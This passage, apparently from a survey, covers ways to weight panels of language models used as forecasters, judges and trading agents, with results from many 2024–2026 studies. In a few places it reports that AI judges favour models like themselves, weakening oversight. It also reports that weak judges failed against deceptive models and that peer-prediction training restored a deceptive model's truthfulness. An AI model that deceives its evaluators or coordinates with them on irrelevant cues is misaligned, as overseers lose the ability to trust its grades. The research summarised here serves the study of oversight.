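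The models with the best track records also share the most errors, which is a problem for anyone who weights models by track record. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. Another, less worrying explanation for part of the pattern is that strong models fail mainly on hard questions, some of which are hard because one wrong option is tempting or the answer key is wrong.

Models that all get a question wrong don't always choose the same wrong answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models got wrong. On these questions, the share of models that chose the most popular wrong answer was spread fairly evenly from 23%, about what random choices would give, to 100%.

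*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger agreement among 15 newer models on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%.

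The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average accuracy was about 75%, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that majority voting does not help is too strong. Someone who did not know which model was best would have gained by taking the vote. The votes of the weakest models, at around 58% accuracy, also counted as much as those of the strongest, so shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall.

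They also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and infer that the panel collectively "knows" the answer. But if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, so the figure is not evidence of hidden knowledge that a better weighting scheme could extract.

### Choosing models by accuracy

People who can consult only a few models often choose those with the best records. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, work out when this is right for true-or-false questions, assuming each model is right more than half the time. If the models' errors are independent and their answers are combined optimally, the *k* most accurate models form the best panel of size *k*.

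This can fail when errors are correlated, because a second strong model may repeat the first one's mistakes. Turkmen and colleagues represent this by giving each model a hidden score on every question. Part of the score is the same for all models and reflects how hard the question is, and the rest is the model's own luck. A model errs when its score falls below a threshold. As the panel grows, the individual luck averages out but the shared part remains. If every model has accuracy α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, the panel's error rate never falls below

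Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For models that are right 80% of the time with a correlation of 0.55, this floor is about 13%. Even an unlimited number of such models would therefore remove only about a third of a single model's errors. (The correlation between hidden scores is not the same as the correlation between errors in the effective-number formula, and is usually higher.)

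Their alternative is to build the panel one model at a time, starting with the most accurate. Each step adds the model whose answers provide the most information about the correct answer beyond what the panel's existing answers provide. This requires a set of questions with known answers, which is also used to decide how to combine the panel's answers. For each pattern of answers, such as "true, true, false", the method looks up whether the correct answer in that set was more often true or false.

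One test used MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, converted to true-or-false form. When models were chosen by accuracy alone, the first four were all from OpenAI. The new method began with two of these, GPT-5-chat and GPT-4.1, then added models from Qwen, Moonshot and Google that were 5 to 10 points less accurate. On these questions, the hidden correlations were about 0.7 to 0.8 between models in the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models in different families.

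| Test | Most accurate models | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Error on medical questions (panel of five for the new method) | 17.0% | 16.3% |
| Error on general knowledge questions, panel of six | 14.9% | 14.1% |

The gains are small, about 12 answers on the medical test set of 1,673 questions. In one run, GPT-5-chat alone was wrong on 16.9% of the medical questions, so the panel chosen for accuracy gained essentially nothing from its extra members, and the better panel gained only about half a percentage point.

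Choosing models simply because they disagreed did no better. A third method rewarded accuracy but penalised models for giving the same answers as the rest of the panel. It overstated how much such models duplicated each other because it ignored the information in their shared errors. After choosing GPT-5-chat, it added two models that were right only 66% to 67% of the time, and its error rate levelled off at around 17.3%.

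Larger panels also made more errors. With all 13 models, the error rate on general knowledge questions rose to about 17.1%, compared with about 15% for the best single model. Thirteen true-or-false answers can form 8,192 patterns, and there were only 8,000 questions for learning how to interpret them.

### When a second, weaker model helps

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, studied the simplest panel, one stronger and one weaker model. A *rescue* is a question that only the weaker model gets right, and a *possible damage* is one that only the stronger model gets right. The share of questions that are possible damages always exceeds the share that are rescues by exactly the gap in accuracy. For example, if the stronger model is right on 70% of questions and the weaker on 65%, the difference between the two shares is 5 percentage points.

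Combining the models turns only some of these questions into actual gains and losses. Ali's approximate law is

change in accuracy ≈ a × (possible rescues) − b × (possible damages),

where *a* and *b* are the fractions for which the weaker model changes the result. Each model answered every question 24 times, and the combined answer was the one with the most votes after weighting. With 40% of the total weight on the weaker model, *a* averaged 0.338 and *b* averaged 0.165 on a set of 3,000 science questions. Rescues succeeded more often than damages because a model tends to be less consistent when it is wrong, which makes it easier to outvote.

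The table applies these averages to a stronger model with 70% accuracy. It assumes that the weaker model rescues 30% as many questions as it would if the two models' errors were independent. This ratio is typical of the more similar pairs in Ali's data.

| Weaker model's accuracy | Possible rescues | Possible damages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points | +1.1 points |
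| 65% | 5.9 points | 10.9 points | +0.2 points |
| 60% | 5.4 points | 15.4 points | −0.7 points |

A partner that is 10 points worse therefore does harm at this weight, even though it could correct more than 5% of the stronger model's answers.

Ali tested all 45 pairs of ten open-weight models, with 40% of the weight on the weaker model. On the 3,000 science questions, 20 pairs scored higher than their stronger member, the best by 2.7 points. Only 11 did so on a second science test of 198 questions, and seven on digital-forensics tasks in which the models used software tools. The law, using the same *a* and *b*, ranked the pairs fairly well on these two new tests, with rank correlations of 0.51 and 0.84 between predicted and actual gains. It predicted the size of the gains poorly on the second science test, where predicting no change for every pair would have been slightly more accurate.

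The ordinary correlation between two models' errors predicted almost nothing about how useful they would be as partners. A weak model has a low correlation with a strong one partly because it fails on so many questions that the strong one gets right, so a low correlation can indicate a bad partner as easily as a useful one. A measure that allows for this, by comparing the number of possible rescues with the number expected if the models' errors were independent, worked better.

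A weaker model can raise a pair's accuracy if it gets little weight. In the forensics tasks, the strongest model was right on 31.1% and the weaker model on 22.4%. Giving the weaker model 40% of the weight lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. Giving it between a twelfth and a sixth of the stronger model's weight raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, because it then only broke ties. But this gain came from only two of the 98 tasks. For 35 of the 45 pairs, no weight on the weaker model improved accuracy.

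When it is possible to test a pair of models together, doing so is better than relying on the law. With two answers per question from each model, measuring the gain directly ranked the pairs better than the law did (0.90 against 0.73).

### Weights learned from past answers

A statistician can also estimate the weights from the data, as in the regression methods for human panels. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 language models for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. The models ranged from small ones that run on a personal computer to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none could search the internet.

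All the questions already had answers, which a model might have seen in training. Douven therefore set aside 94 "clean" questions that were settled after 1 September 2025, later than any of the models' training data, and used the other 160 to fit the weights. One method, *logistic regression*, multiplied each model's probability by a learned weight, added up the results and converted the total into a new probability. A small neural network also combined the models' probabilities, but more flexibly.

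| Method | Brier score on the 94 clean questions | Forecasts on the correct side of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the 15 models | 0.313 | 51% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 61% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 57% |

Both learned methods had better Brier scores than every individual model. Douven argues that they succeeded by exploiting differences between the models' errors, not by finding the best models. The absolute values of the regression weights had a rank correlation of 0.48 with how independent each model's errors were from the others', and of −0.08 with individual accuracy. Nine of the 15 weights were negative. Negative weights can be optimal when forecasters share most of their errors, as the two-forecaster formula showed.

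The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it first appears. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, better than the plain average and the neural network and nearly as good as the regression. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. The models contributed some information, but the regression was on the correct side of 50% for only 54 of the 94 questions, and always answering "no" would have been right on 50.

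The significance tests fit this reading. The regression beat the plain average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its advantage came from a few large improvements. The difference was not significant in two of the three tests (p = 0.84 and p = 0.12), but it was in the third, which takes the size of each improvement into account (p = 0.002). The neural network had a smaller average gain but beat the plain average on 62 questions, and the difference was significant in all three tests. The correlation of 0.48 is based on only 15 models and falls slightly short of the usual threshold for significance.

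Douven also searched for a simple formula to imitate the neural network. The simplest useful one subtracted Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and converted the difference into a probability. It scored 0.243 on the clean questions, almost as well as the regression with all 15 models. Douven thinks this suggests that most of the benefit of combining models comes from a few complementary errors. But the formula can only produce probabilities between 27% and 73%, so it too avoids confident mistakes. The network it imitates had also trained on about half of the clean questions.

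Douven's study therefore gives good evidence that a plain average of models can be a poor forecast, but only tentative evidence that independence matters more than accuracy in choosing weights. Douven recommends that future studies use at least 200 to 300 clean questions, which is enough to both fit and test the weights on them.

These models were also much worse than the bots in recent tournaments. Even when Douven used the market price from the date each model's training data ended, the model's Brier score was 1.6 to 2.6 times the market's. The Metaculus bots that nearly matched professional forecasters answered questions about current events and could look for news.

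### Records inflated by leaked answers

Douven's data also show how a model can improve its track record by remembering answers. Every model with enough data was more accurate on questions settled before its training data ended, by between 5 and 26 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of these questions and 44% of later ones. Its training data ran until August 2025, so three-quarters of the original 208 questions had been settled by then. Mistral 7B, whose training data ended in March 2023, had no such advantage on any question.

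The ranking changed a lot on clean questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second to ninth, and the small model LLaMA 3.1 8B rose from 14th to sixth. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.53. Leaked answers explain only part of this change, since luck alone would reorder models on a set of 94 questions. But 48 of the clean questions were also in the original set, which should have made the rankings more alike.

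Comparing groups of models gives firmer evidence, because it averages out some of the luck. On the original questions, the average forecast of the five small models had a Brier score 36% higher (worse) than that of the ten larger ones. On the clean questions, whose answers the models could not have seen, it was only 9% higher, so most of the larger models' apparent advantage disappeared.

A weighting algorithm cannot detect this problem from the scores. It would count a remembered answer as a successful forecast and give more weight to whichever model had the latest training data. That model's advantage would vanish on questions about the future. The remedy is to count only questions settled after the training data of every model on the panel ended, but this shortens the record, so luck affects the scores more. Douven's weights came from the 160 older questions, so they might have been better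 if based on a record with fewer remembered answers.

### Can shared errors be foreseen?

If shared errors were predictable, people could choose a varied panel before collecting a long record. The most obvious clue is a common origin, which predicted shared errors in several of these studies. In *SynthAVE*, judges from the same family had an average error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Turkmen and colleagues found differences at least as large between same-family and different-family pairs on medical questions, while Kim and colleagues found smaller effects of company and architecture.

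Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, found no such effect. Their paper is mainly about estimating models' reliability without knowing the correct answers, but they also tested nine small models for shared errors on 1,560 questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than they would have if their errors were independent. The excess was 10.3 percentage points for pairs with the same pre-training lineage and 11.6 points for other pairs. Rozza and colleagues therefore caution against assuming that models chosen from different families will make different errors.

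Nine models make only 36 pairs, so this result can't outweigh the larger studies, but it shows that choosing models with different origins doesn't guarantee independent errors. Kim and colleagues found an extreme case on Helm, where one model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information linked the two models.

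Manrique and colleagues also report that similarity between models depended more on ability than on which company made them. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But they counted agreement on all answers, including correct ones. Two models that are right on 87% and 90.5% of questions must agree on at least 77% of them, whatever errors they make. The result is therefore weak evidence about shared mistakes.

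Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict shared errors from how models write. They collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts unrelated to the later tests. For each pair of models, they joined two answers to the same prompt and compressed the joined text with a program that shortens text by finding patterns. If its compressed size is little more than that of one answer alone, the two answers share much of their structure. To remove the effects of length and character frequency, they compared this measurement with the same measurement on scrambled text.

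Tieman and Markou then found that models that differed more on this measure shared fewer wrong answers across ten benchmarks, after allowing for the models' accuracy and for how similar their answers were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.22 (95% confidence interval −0.31 to −0.12), which accounts for about 5% of the remaining variation between pairs. The relationship was in the expected direction on all ten benchmarks but statistically clear on only four. The correlation was only about half as strong when they used better methods to measure similarity of meaning. It was somewhat stronger with a version of the measure that removed each model's general tendencies.

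The measure had a modest practical benefit. Tieman and Markou formed panels of five models, and each panel gave an answer only if at least three members agreed. Panels chosen for variety in writing gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other panels of equally accurate models. They also gave slightly more correct answers (72.4 against 71.6). Choosing for variety thus avoided roughly one wrong answer in ten, and did not require any known answers.

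When the answers are known, it is better to measure shared errors directly. With 300 scored questions, an error correlation of 0.5 has a margin of error of less than 0.1, precise enough to distinguish a panel worth two advisors from one worth ten. But the result applies only to similar questions. In Turkmen and colleagues' tests, the average correlation between models' hidden scores was 0.55 on medical questions and 0.90 on judging whether film reviews were positive. A panel may therefore be much less varied on questions people can't score than its results on scored questions suggest.

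## AI evaluators weighted without reliable answers

Events eventually show which forecasters were right, but they rarely show whether an evaluator correctly graded an essay, an argument or another model's conduct. People who want to weight evaluators therefore score them against expert grades on a small sample, the opinions of ordinary people, or the verdicts of other evaluators.

Expert grades are expensive, and people often disagree. In Kohli's main test, 100 people had labelled each item, and the majority's label counted as correct. At least 80% of the labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority.

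Agreement with other evaluators is very easy to measure, but it can mislead. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a common measure of disagreement gives a unanimous panel the same score whether it is right or wrong.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating the error rates of observers when nobody knows the correct answers. A simple version for judges who mark each answer as pass or fail has four steps.

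1. Guess the correct verdict on each answer by majority vote.
2. Estimate each judge's accuracy, *p*, as the share of these guesses it agrees with.
3. Give each judge a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)) and take a weighted vote to get new guesses.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

The full method uses probabilities instead of firm guesses, and separately estimates how often each judge passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones. The weights in step 3 are the best possible if the estimated accuracies are correct and the judges err independently. A judge that is right less than half the time gets a negative weight, so its vote counts for the opposite verdict.

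Agreement can reveal accuracy because two accurate judges must usually agree. If judges 1 and 2 err independently and agree on a share *a* of the answers, then

2a − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1).

Three judges give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies. For example, if the pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of the answers, the accuracies could be 90%, 80% and 70%. They could also be 10%, 20% and 30%, because judges who are usually wrong agree just as often. Choosing between the two sets requires assuming that most judges do better than chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that this ambiguity disappears when there are three or more possible answers, though their proof still requires independent errors.

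### Five judges, three with the same bias

Suppose five judges grade 100 answers. Judges A, B and C pass long answers and fail short ones, a rule that gives the correct verdict on 70 of the 100. Each departs from the rule on three answers, two where the rule is right and one where it is wrong. Judges D and E read the content, and each gets ten answers wrong, seven where the length rule is right and three where it is wrong. The nine departures and twenty errors all fall on different answers.

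| | A, B and C (each) | D and E (each) |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 69% | 90% |
| Agreement with the first majority vote | 96% | 69% |
| Final estimated accuracy | 97% | 66% |
| Final weight | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The biased judges end up with 89% of the total weight. If A and B each had 69% accuracy and erred independently, they would agree on only 57% of the answers, but they agree on 94%. A method that assumes independence can fit this level of agreement only by estimating that both are very accurate.

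Reweighting also makes the verdicts slightly worse. The first majority vote is right on 73 answers, including three where one biased judge agrees with D and E. After reweighting, the other two biased judges outvote those three judges on these answers, and the total falls to 70. Weights based on the judges' true accuracies would have given 94 correct verdicts.

### Nine models without an answer key

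The method can work well when shared errors are less dominant. Rozza and colleagues tried it on their nine small language models. The models answered questions instead of grading answers, so the researchers could check the results. They sampled eight answers to each question from each model, estimated a single reliability for each model from half of the questions, and tested the weights on the other half.

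| Method | Uses correct answers? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, one answer per model | No | 63.0% |
| Sampled answers, equal weights | No | 71.4% |
| Best single model | Yes | 75.0% |
| Sampled answers, weights from measured accuracy | Yes | 76.2% |
| Sampled answers, weights from agreement | No | 76.9% |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that either method is better. Most of the gain over majority voting came from using all eight sampled answers, and weighting added 5.5 points.

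On a third of the questions, at least one model gave the correct answer, but it was not the clear favourite. Agreement-based weighting selected it on 55.5% of these questions, compared with 6.2% for majority voting. The wide range in the models' individual accuracies, from 24% to 75%, probably helped.

Success also depended on where the calculation started. With only one answer per model, a second solution fits the votes better than the one the researchers used, but it gives the strongest models negative weights and is right only about 9% of the time. In a variant that counted each model's eight samples as one piece of evidence, 58 of the 84 possible three-model panels failed, averaging 16% accuracy. Comparing the final answers with the most popular ones revealed 54 of these failures without an answer key.

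The method gave its chosen answers an average probability of 0.991, although only 76.9% were correct. This overconfidence arose partly because the method treated eight samples from one model as eight independent pieces of evidence. Counting them as one reduced the average to 0.917, which is still far too high. Anyone who used these probabilities to decide which verdicts to check would check very few.

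### Modelling shared errors

Rozza and colleagues also tried to account for shared errors. They gave each question a hidden "lure", a wrong answer that could attract several models at once, and estimated how susceptible each model was. The adjustment lowered accuracy by 0.6 points when they grouped models by ancestry and by 0.4 points when they put all nine in one group.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) got better results with a different approach in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*. They estimated how strongly each pair of judges tends to vote together, and let that strength vary with the correct verdict. Their six judges included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

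| Task | Equal votes | Weights assuming independence | Pairwise dependence included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80% | 82% | 90% |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69% | 72% | 79% |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60% | 61% | 68% |

These gains did not require known correct answers, but they required votes on 1,000 to 3,000 items. The method needs that many because six judges form 15 pairs, and it estimates each pair's tendency twice.

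Balasubramanian and colleagues also prove that adding judges need not fix the problem, even if each judge is better than chance. In their example, judges tend to vote as a bloc when the correct verdict is "yes", and occasionally the bloc votes "no". A method that assumes the judges are independent treats that lopsided vote as overwhelming evidence for "no", so it keeps making this mistake however many judges there are. The ideal method answers "yes", because votes this lopsided occur only when "yes" is correct.

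Even a good model of the dependence between judges doesn't always reveal which group is biased. In the five-judge example, two hidden factors explain the votes. Judges A, B and C follow one, and D and E follow the other. The model fits the votes equally well whichever factor we treat as the truth.

### Judges favour models like themselves

Shared errors also affect the grades that judges give. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models are with a statistic called CAPA:

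CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

*Chance agreement* is how often two models would agree, given their accuracies, if they answered independently. For example, two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2/3, or 65.3%, by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.42. The real calculation uses the probabilities the models give to every option, so it also reflects their confidence.

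Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The same models also answered the questions in multiple-choice form, which measured their real accuracy. Judges gave higher grades to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. This is partly because accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

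In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's. But the Llama model had done better on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51% to the small Qwen model's 41%.

The judges may have favoured similar models without recognising them, since a judge without an answer key will naturally accept a mistake it would have made itself. Either way, if judges get more weight for agreeing with one another, a group of similar models can gain influence as judges and then give higher grades to models like themselves.

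### How much measured accuracy helps

When some correct verdicts are available, people can weight judges by their measured accuracy. Kohli tested this on nine judges, and Li (2026) tested it on much larger panels in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*. Both also tried log-odds or correlation-based weights, but of these, the table includes only Li's log-odds results. The last column shows the best single judge in Kohli's tests and the best three judges in Li's.

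| Test | Judges | Equal votes | Weights proportional to accuracy | Log-odds weights | Best judges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 72.0% | 72.2% | – | 71.8% |
| Kohli, SNLI | 9 | 77.7% | 77.7% | – | 84.2% |
| Kohli, AlphaNLI | 9 | 88.7% | 88.7% | – | 91.2% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 92.7% | 92.7% | – | 95.5% |
| Li, JudgeBench | 38 | 70.4% | 70.7% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Li, RewardBench | 104 | 90.2% | 91.0% | 93.6% | 95.7% |

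(MNLI, SNLI and AlphaNLI test reasoning about short texts. In the other two tests, judges choose the better of two responses.)

Weights proportional to accuracy barely helped, partly because they hardly differ from equal weights. On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were between 64% and 72% accurate. The four best together would have less weight than the other five, so these weights could do little more than break ties. Log-odds weights differ more, giving a judge with 90% accuracy 5.4 times the weight of one with 60%, while proportional weights give it 1.5 times.

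Kohli also tried weights that allow for correlations between judges. These weights improved the result on RewardBench but did worse than equal votes on AlphaNLI, much like the unstable weights for human forecasters. Estimating accuracy from the judges' agreement alone lowered the MNLI result to 70.7%.

Dropping weak judges helped most in Li's large panels. Li chose the best three judges using half of the items and tested them on the other half, so the ten-point gain on JudgeBench is fairly convincing. Kohli identified and tested the best single judge on the same items, which slightly overstates its performance.

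Li nevertheless recommends keeping weak judges when the goal is a reliable probability, and correcting the panel's combined probability with about 30 or more trusted verdicts. The reported evidence is hard to accept. After correction, the full JudgeBench panel had an average log loss of 0.016, which means it favoured the wrong response on at most about 2% of items, down from 26% before correction. Adjusting the combined probability should not add that much information, so the result may come from how the test coded the correct responses.

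### Paying judges to predict one another

*Peer prediction* rewards evaluators for giving verdicts that help predict other evaluators' verdicts. It needs no answer key, and its designers try to make honest reporting the best strategy when everyone else is honest.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after seeing another's. The second participant's score is

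ln(probability after) − ln(probability before).

If seeing the second participant's answer raises the probability of the first participant's actual answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the score is 0.47. If it lowers that probability to 0.2, the score is −0.92.

The paper proves that if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. No other equilibrium pays any participant more. A second theorem gives an approximate version for large, varied groups whose starting beliefs differ.

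Qiu and colleagues also used these scores to train an eight-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even when the model making the predictions had only 135 million parameters. Ordinary AI judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

However, evaluators can predict one another by using the same irrelevant clue. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) describes students who grade one another's essays. If everyone else grades by length, a student who reads carefully does extra work and agrees with the others less often. Grading by length is then an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which no student gains by grading differently but the grades contain no information about quality.

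The five judges show how large this incentive can be. If passes and fails are equally common and we apply Qiu and colleagues' score to each pair of judges, A, B and C each average about 0.26 per comparison, while D and E average about 0.08. D could score higher by grading on length too.

Gao and colleagues prove that if graders have more than one clue to coordinate on and the designer doesn't know how those clues are distributed, no scheme based only on reports can always make honest, careful grading the most rewarding equilibrium. Qiu and colleagues' theorem avoids this result by assuming that each participant has only one private answer to report or distort. That assumption is doubtful for AI evaluators, which can respond to length, style and tone as well as quality.

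### Random audits

Gao and colleagues recommend a simpler scheme. A trusted grader checks a random sample of the work, and evaluators earn a reward for matching the trusted grade. They receive a fixed payment for everything else, so an evaluator's payment no longer depends on what the others do.

Suppose careful grading costs an evaluator 0.5 units of effort and raises its chance of matching the trusted grade by 40 percentage points. If each match pays 10 units, careful grading is worthwhile when

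audit rate × 10 × 0.4 > 0.5,

so the trusted grader must check more than one item in eight. Gao and colleagues prove that this scheme needs fewer audits than combining audits with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined, if the aim is to make honest grading the most rewarding equilibrium. Peer prediction adds rewards for coordinating on length, which the audits then have to outweigh. The trusted grades can contain random errors but must not be biased.

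*Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes rating a peer-prediction scheme by the share of tasks that a similar audit scheme would have to check to perform equally well. A rating of 0 means the scheme is no better than paying people at random, and a rating of 1 means it is as good as checking every task.

Audits also provide better weights, even for models that don't respond to rewards. In the five-judge example, auditing 30 randomly chosen answers would put D ahead of A about 97% of the time. Detecting smaller differences between judges takes far more audits, as in forecasting tournaments.

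Kohli cites a proof by Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, using its verdicts can't reduce the number of trusted answers needed by more than half. In that case, someone who would otherwise need 1,000 expert grades would still need at least 500.

An easier check is to show a judge the same two responses in the opposite order. If its preference changes, at least one of its verdicts was wrong. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger judges it tested, changed 14.7% of its verdicts, so its average error rate over the two orders must have been at least 7.35%. Across eight judges, those that changed their verdicts less often were more accurate, with a correlation of −0.96. However, a judge with a consistent bias, such as always preferring the longer response,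 would still pass this check.

### Separate weights for each subject

Giving a model a single weight can hide large differences in its accuracy across tasks. In Rozza and colleagues' panel, one small model was right on 74% of arithmetic problems but only 38% of multiple-choice questions. The strongest model overall scored 57.5% on arithmetic and 76.5% on multiple choice. Yet estimating separate weights for each task raised the panel's accuracy only from 76.9% to 77.3%, partly because arithmetic made up 120 of the 1,560 questions.

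*Who can we trust?* (2026) found that one reliability figure per judge is often enough, because a judge's reliability is fairly stable across the qualities it assesses. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) instead predicts each judge's reliability on each item, then selects the judges with the highest predictions and weights them by those predictions.

Giving a judge a separate weight for each subject leaves fewer audited answers to estimate each weight. With 300 audited answers, the estimated accuracy of a judge that is right 80% of the time has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. If those answers are split equally among ten subjects, the margin for each subject rises to about 14 points. Separate weights are therefore worthwhile mainly when judges' accuracy varies greatly between subjects, or when each subject has many audited answers.

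## AI agents trading with real money

A market weights traders by the money they put into trades, so it needs no grader or weighting formula. In 2026 several research teams gave models real or simulated money to trade with, and their results give some idea of whether the money goes to the more accurate models.

### Six models with $10,000 each

*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi, a US exchange for bets on events. The experiment ran for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its account balance and its recent results, and could search the web, take notes and trade. All six saw the same 29 series of markets, on subjects from temperatures to the Oscars. No model could put more than 15% of its account into one market.

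All six lost money. The table shows how often each model won the bets it held until the outcome was known, and its returns before and after 14 February. (The "after" column follows from the two other return columns.)

| Model | Bets won | Return to 14 February | Return after 14 February | Return over 57 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 30.9% | −7.2% | −9.5% | −16.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 51.9% | −4.4% | −16.3% | −20.0% |
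| GPT-5.2 | 48.0% | −11.9% | −9.8% | −20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 41.0% | −7.2% | −20.2% | −25.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.8% | −25.3% | −7.0% | −30.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 15.4% | −26.8% | −5.4% | −30.8% |

Models that won more of their bets tended to keep more of their money, with a rank correlation of 0.66. With only six models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 9% of the time. The clearest exception is GLM, which ranked first in money kept but fourth in bets won.

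Most of the lost money went to other traders on Kalshi, so the models' shares of the remaining money hardly changed. Weighting the models by their final balances would have given GLM 18.4% and Grok 4.1 Fast 15.2%, compared with 16.7% each under equal weights.

Early results also predicted later ones poorly. The two models that lost most before 14 February lost least afterwards, and the two that lost most afterwards had been among the top three. Zhang and colleagues note that in the second period it mattered whether a model kept trading at all. A model that stops betting avoids further losses without becoming a better forecaster.

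The experiment was too small and too short to establish which of the six models was best. Each model had only one account, so its skill can't be separated from the luck of that run. On 6 February, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after 17 days of correct predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in about five hours, when several related bets went wrong together. Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather, so the ranking is weak evidence of skill on other subjects. The results do suggest that these models, with these tools and instructions, could not beat Kalshi's prices after trading costs.

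From 9 February the same models also traded real money on Polymarket, a larger exchange, where they could choose any market. Zhang and colleagues report an average return of −1.1% there, compared with −22.6% on Kalshi over the same four weeks. But the Kalshi figure seems to cover the whole 57 days, since the models' combined balance fell by only about 12% after 14 February. So the gap for matching periods was probably smaller, though still large.

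Win rates were even less related to returns on Polymarket. Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled bets and lost 1.85% of its money, while GLM won 10.5% of its bets and lost only 0.09%. Grok 4.1 Fast had the best return of the six, which was zero because it made no trades.

### Whether profit measures predictive ability

Zhang and colleagues based their benchmark on the idea that "profitable trading requires accurate prediction". They argue that prices already reflect the crowd's estimate, so a model can profit only by finding events the crowd has mispriced. In their view, a model that buys a contract at 20 cents and wins has shown a real edge.

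One such win is weak evidence, because a buyer with no skill wins one in five 20-cent bets if the price is right. It would take about 420 independent bets to reliably distinguish someone who wins 25% of them from someone who wins the expected 20%. The six models held an average of about 117 bets each until the outcome was known, and many of those were related.

The share of bets won can't replace a proper score either, because it ignores the price of each bet. A trader who buys at 20 cents and wins 25% of the time earns 25% on average, while one who buys at 90 cents and wins 85% of the time loses about 6%.

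In *PolyBench*, Cheng, Liu and Long (2026) compared accuracy with profit on many more questions, but without real money. They recorded prices, traders' offers and news on Polymarket from 6 to 12 February 2026. Each of seven models then made about 5,100 predictions, and the researchers simulated what its bets would have earned against the recorded offers. Models could skip a market, and staked up to $10 per bet depending on their stated confidence.

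| Model | Bets on the right side | Return | Rank by return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | +6.2% | 2 |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | +17.6% | 1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | −12.1% | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | −17.8% | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.5% | −11.4% | 4 |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | −9.2% | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 42.6% | −25.2% | 7 |

The two models that made money were the two most accurate, and the least accurate model lost the most. Among the rest, the ranking by accuracy did not match the ranking by returns. Trinity picked the wrong side more often than the right one, but lost less money than three models that were right more than half the time.

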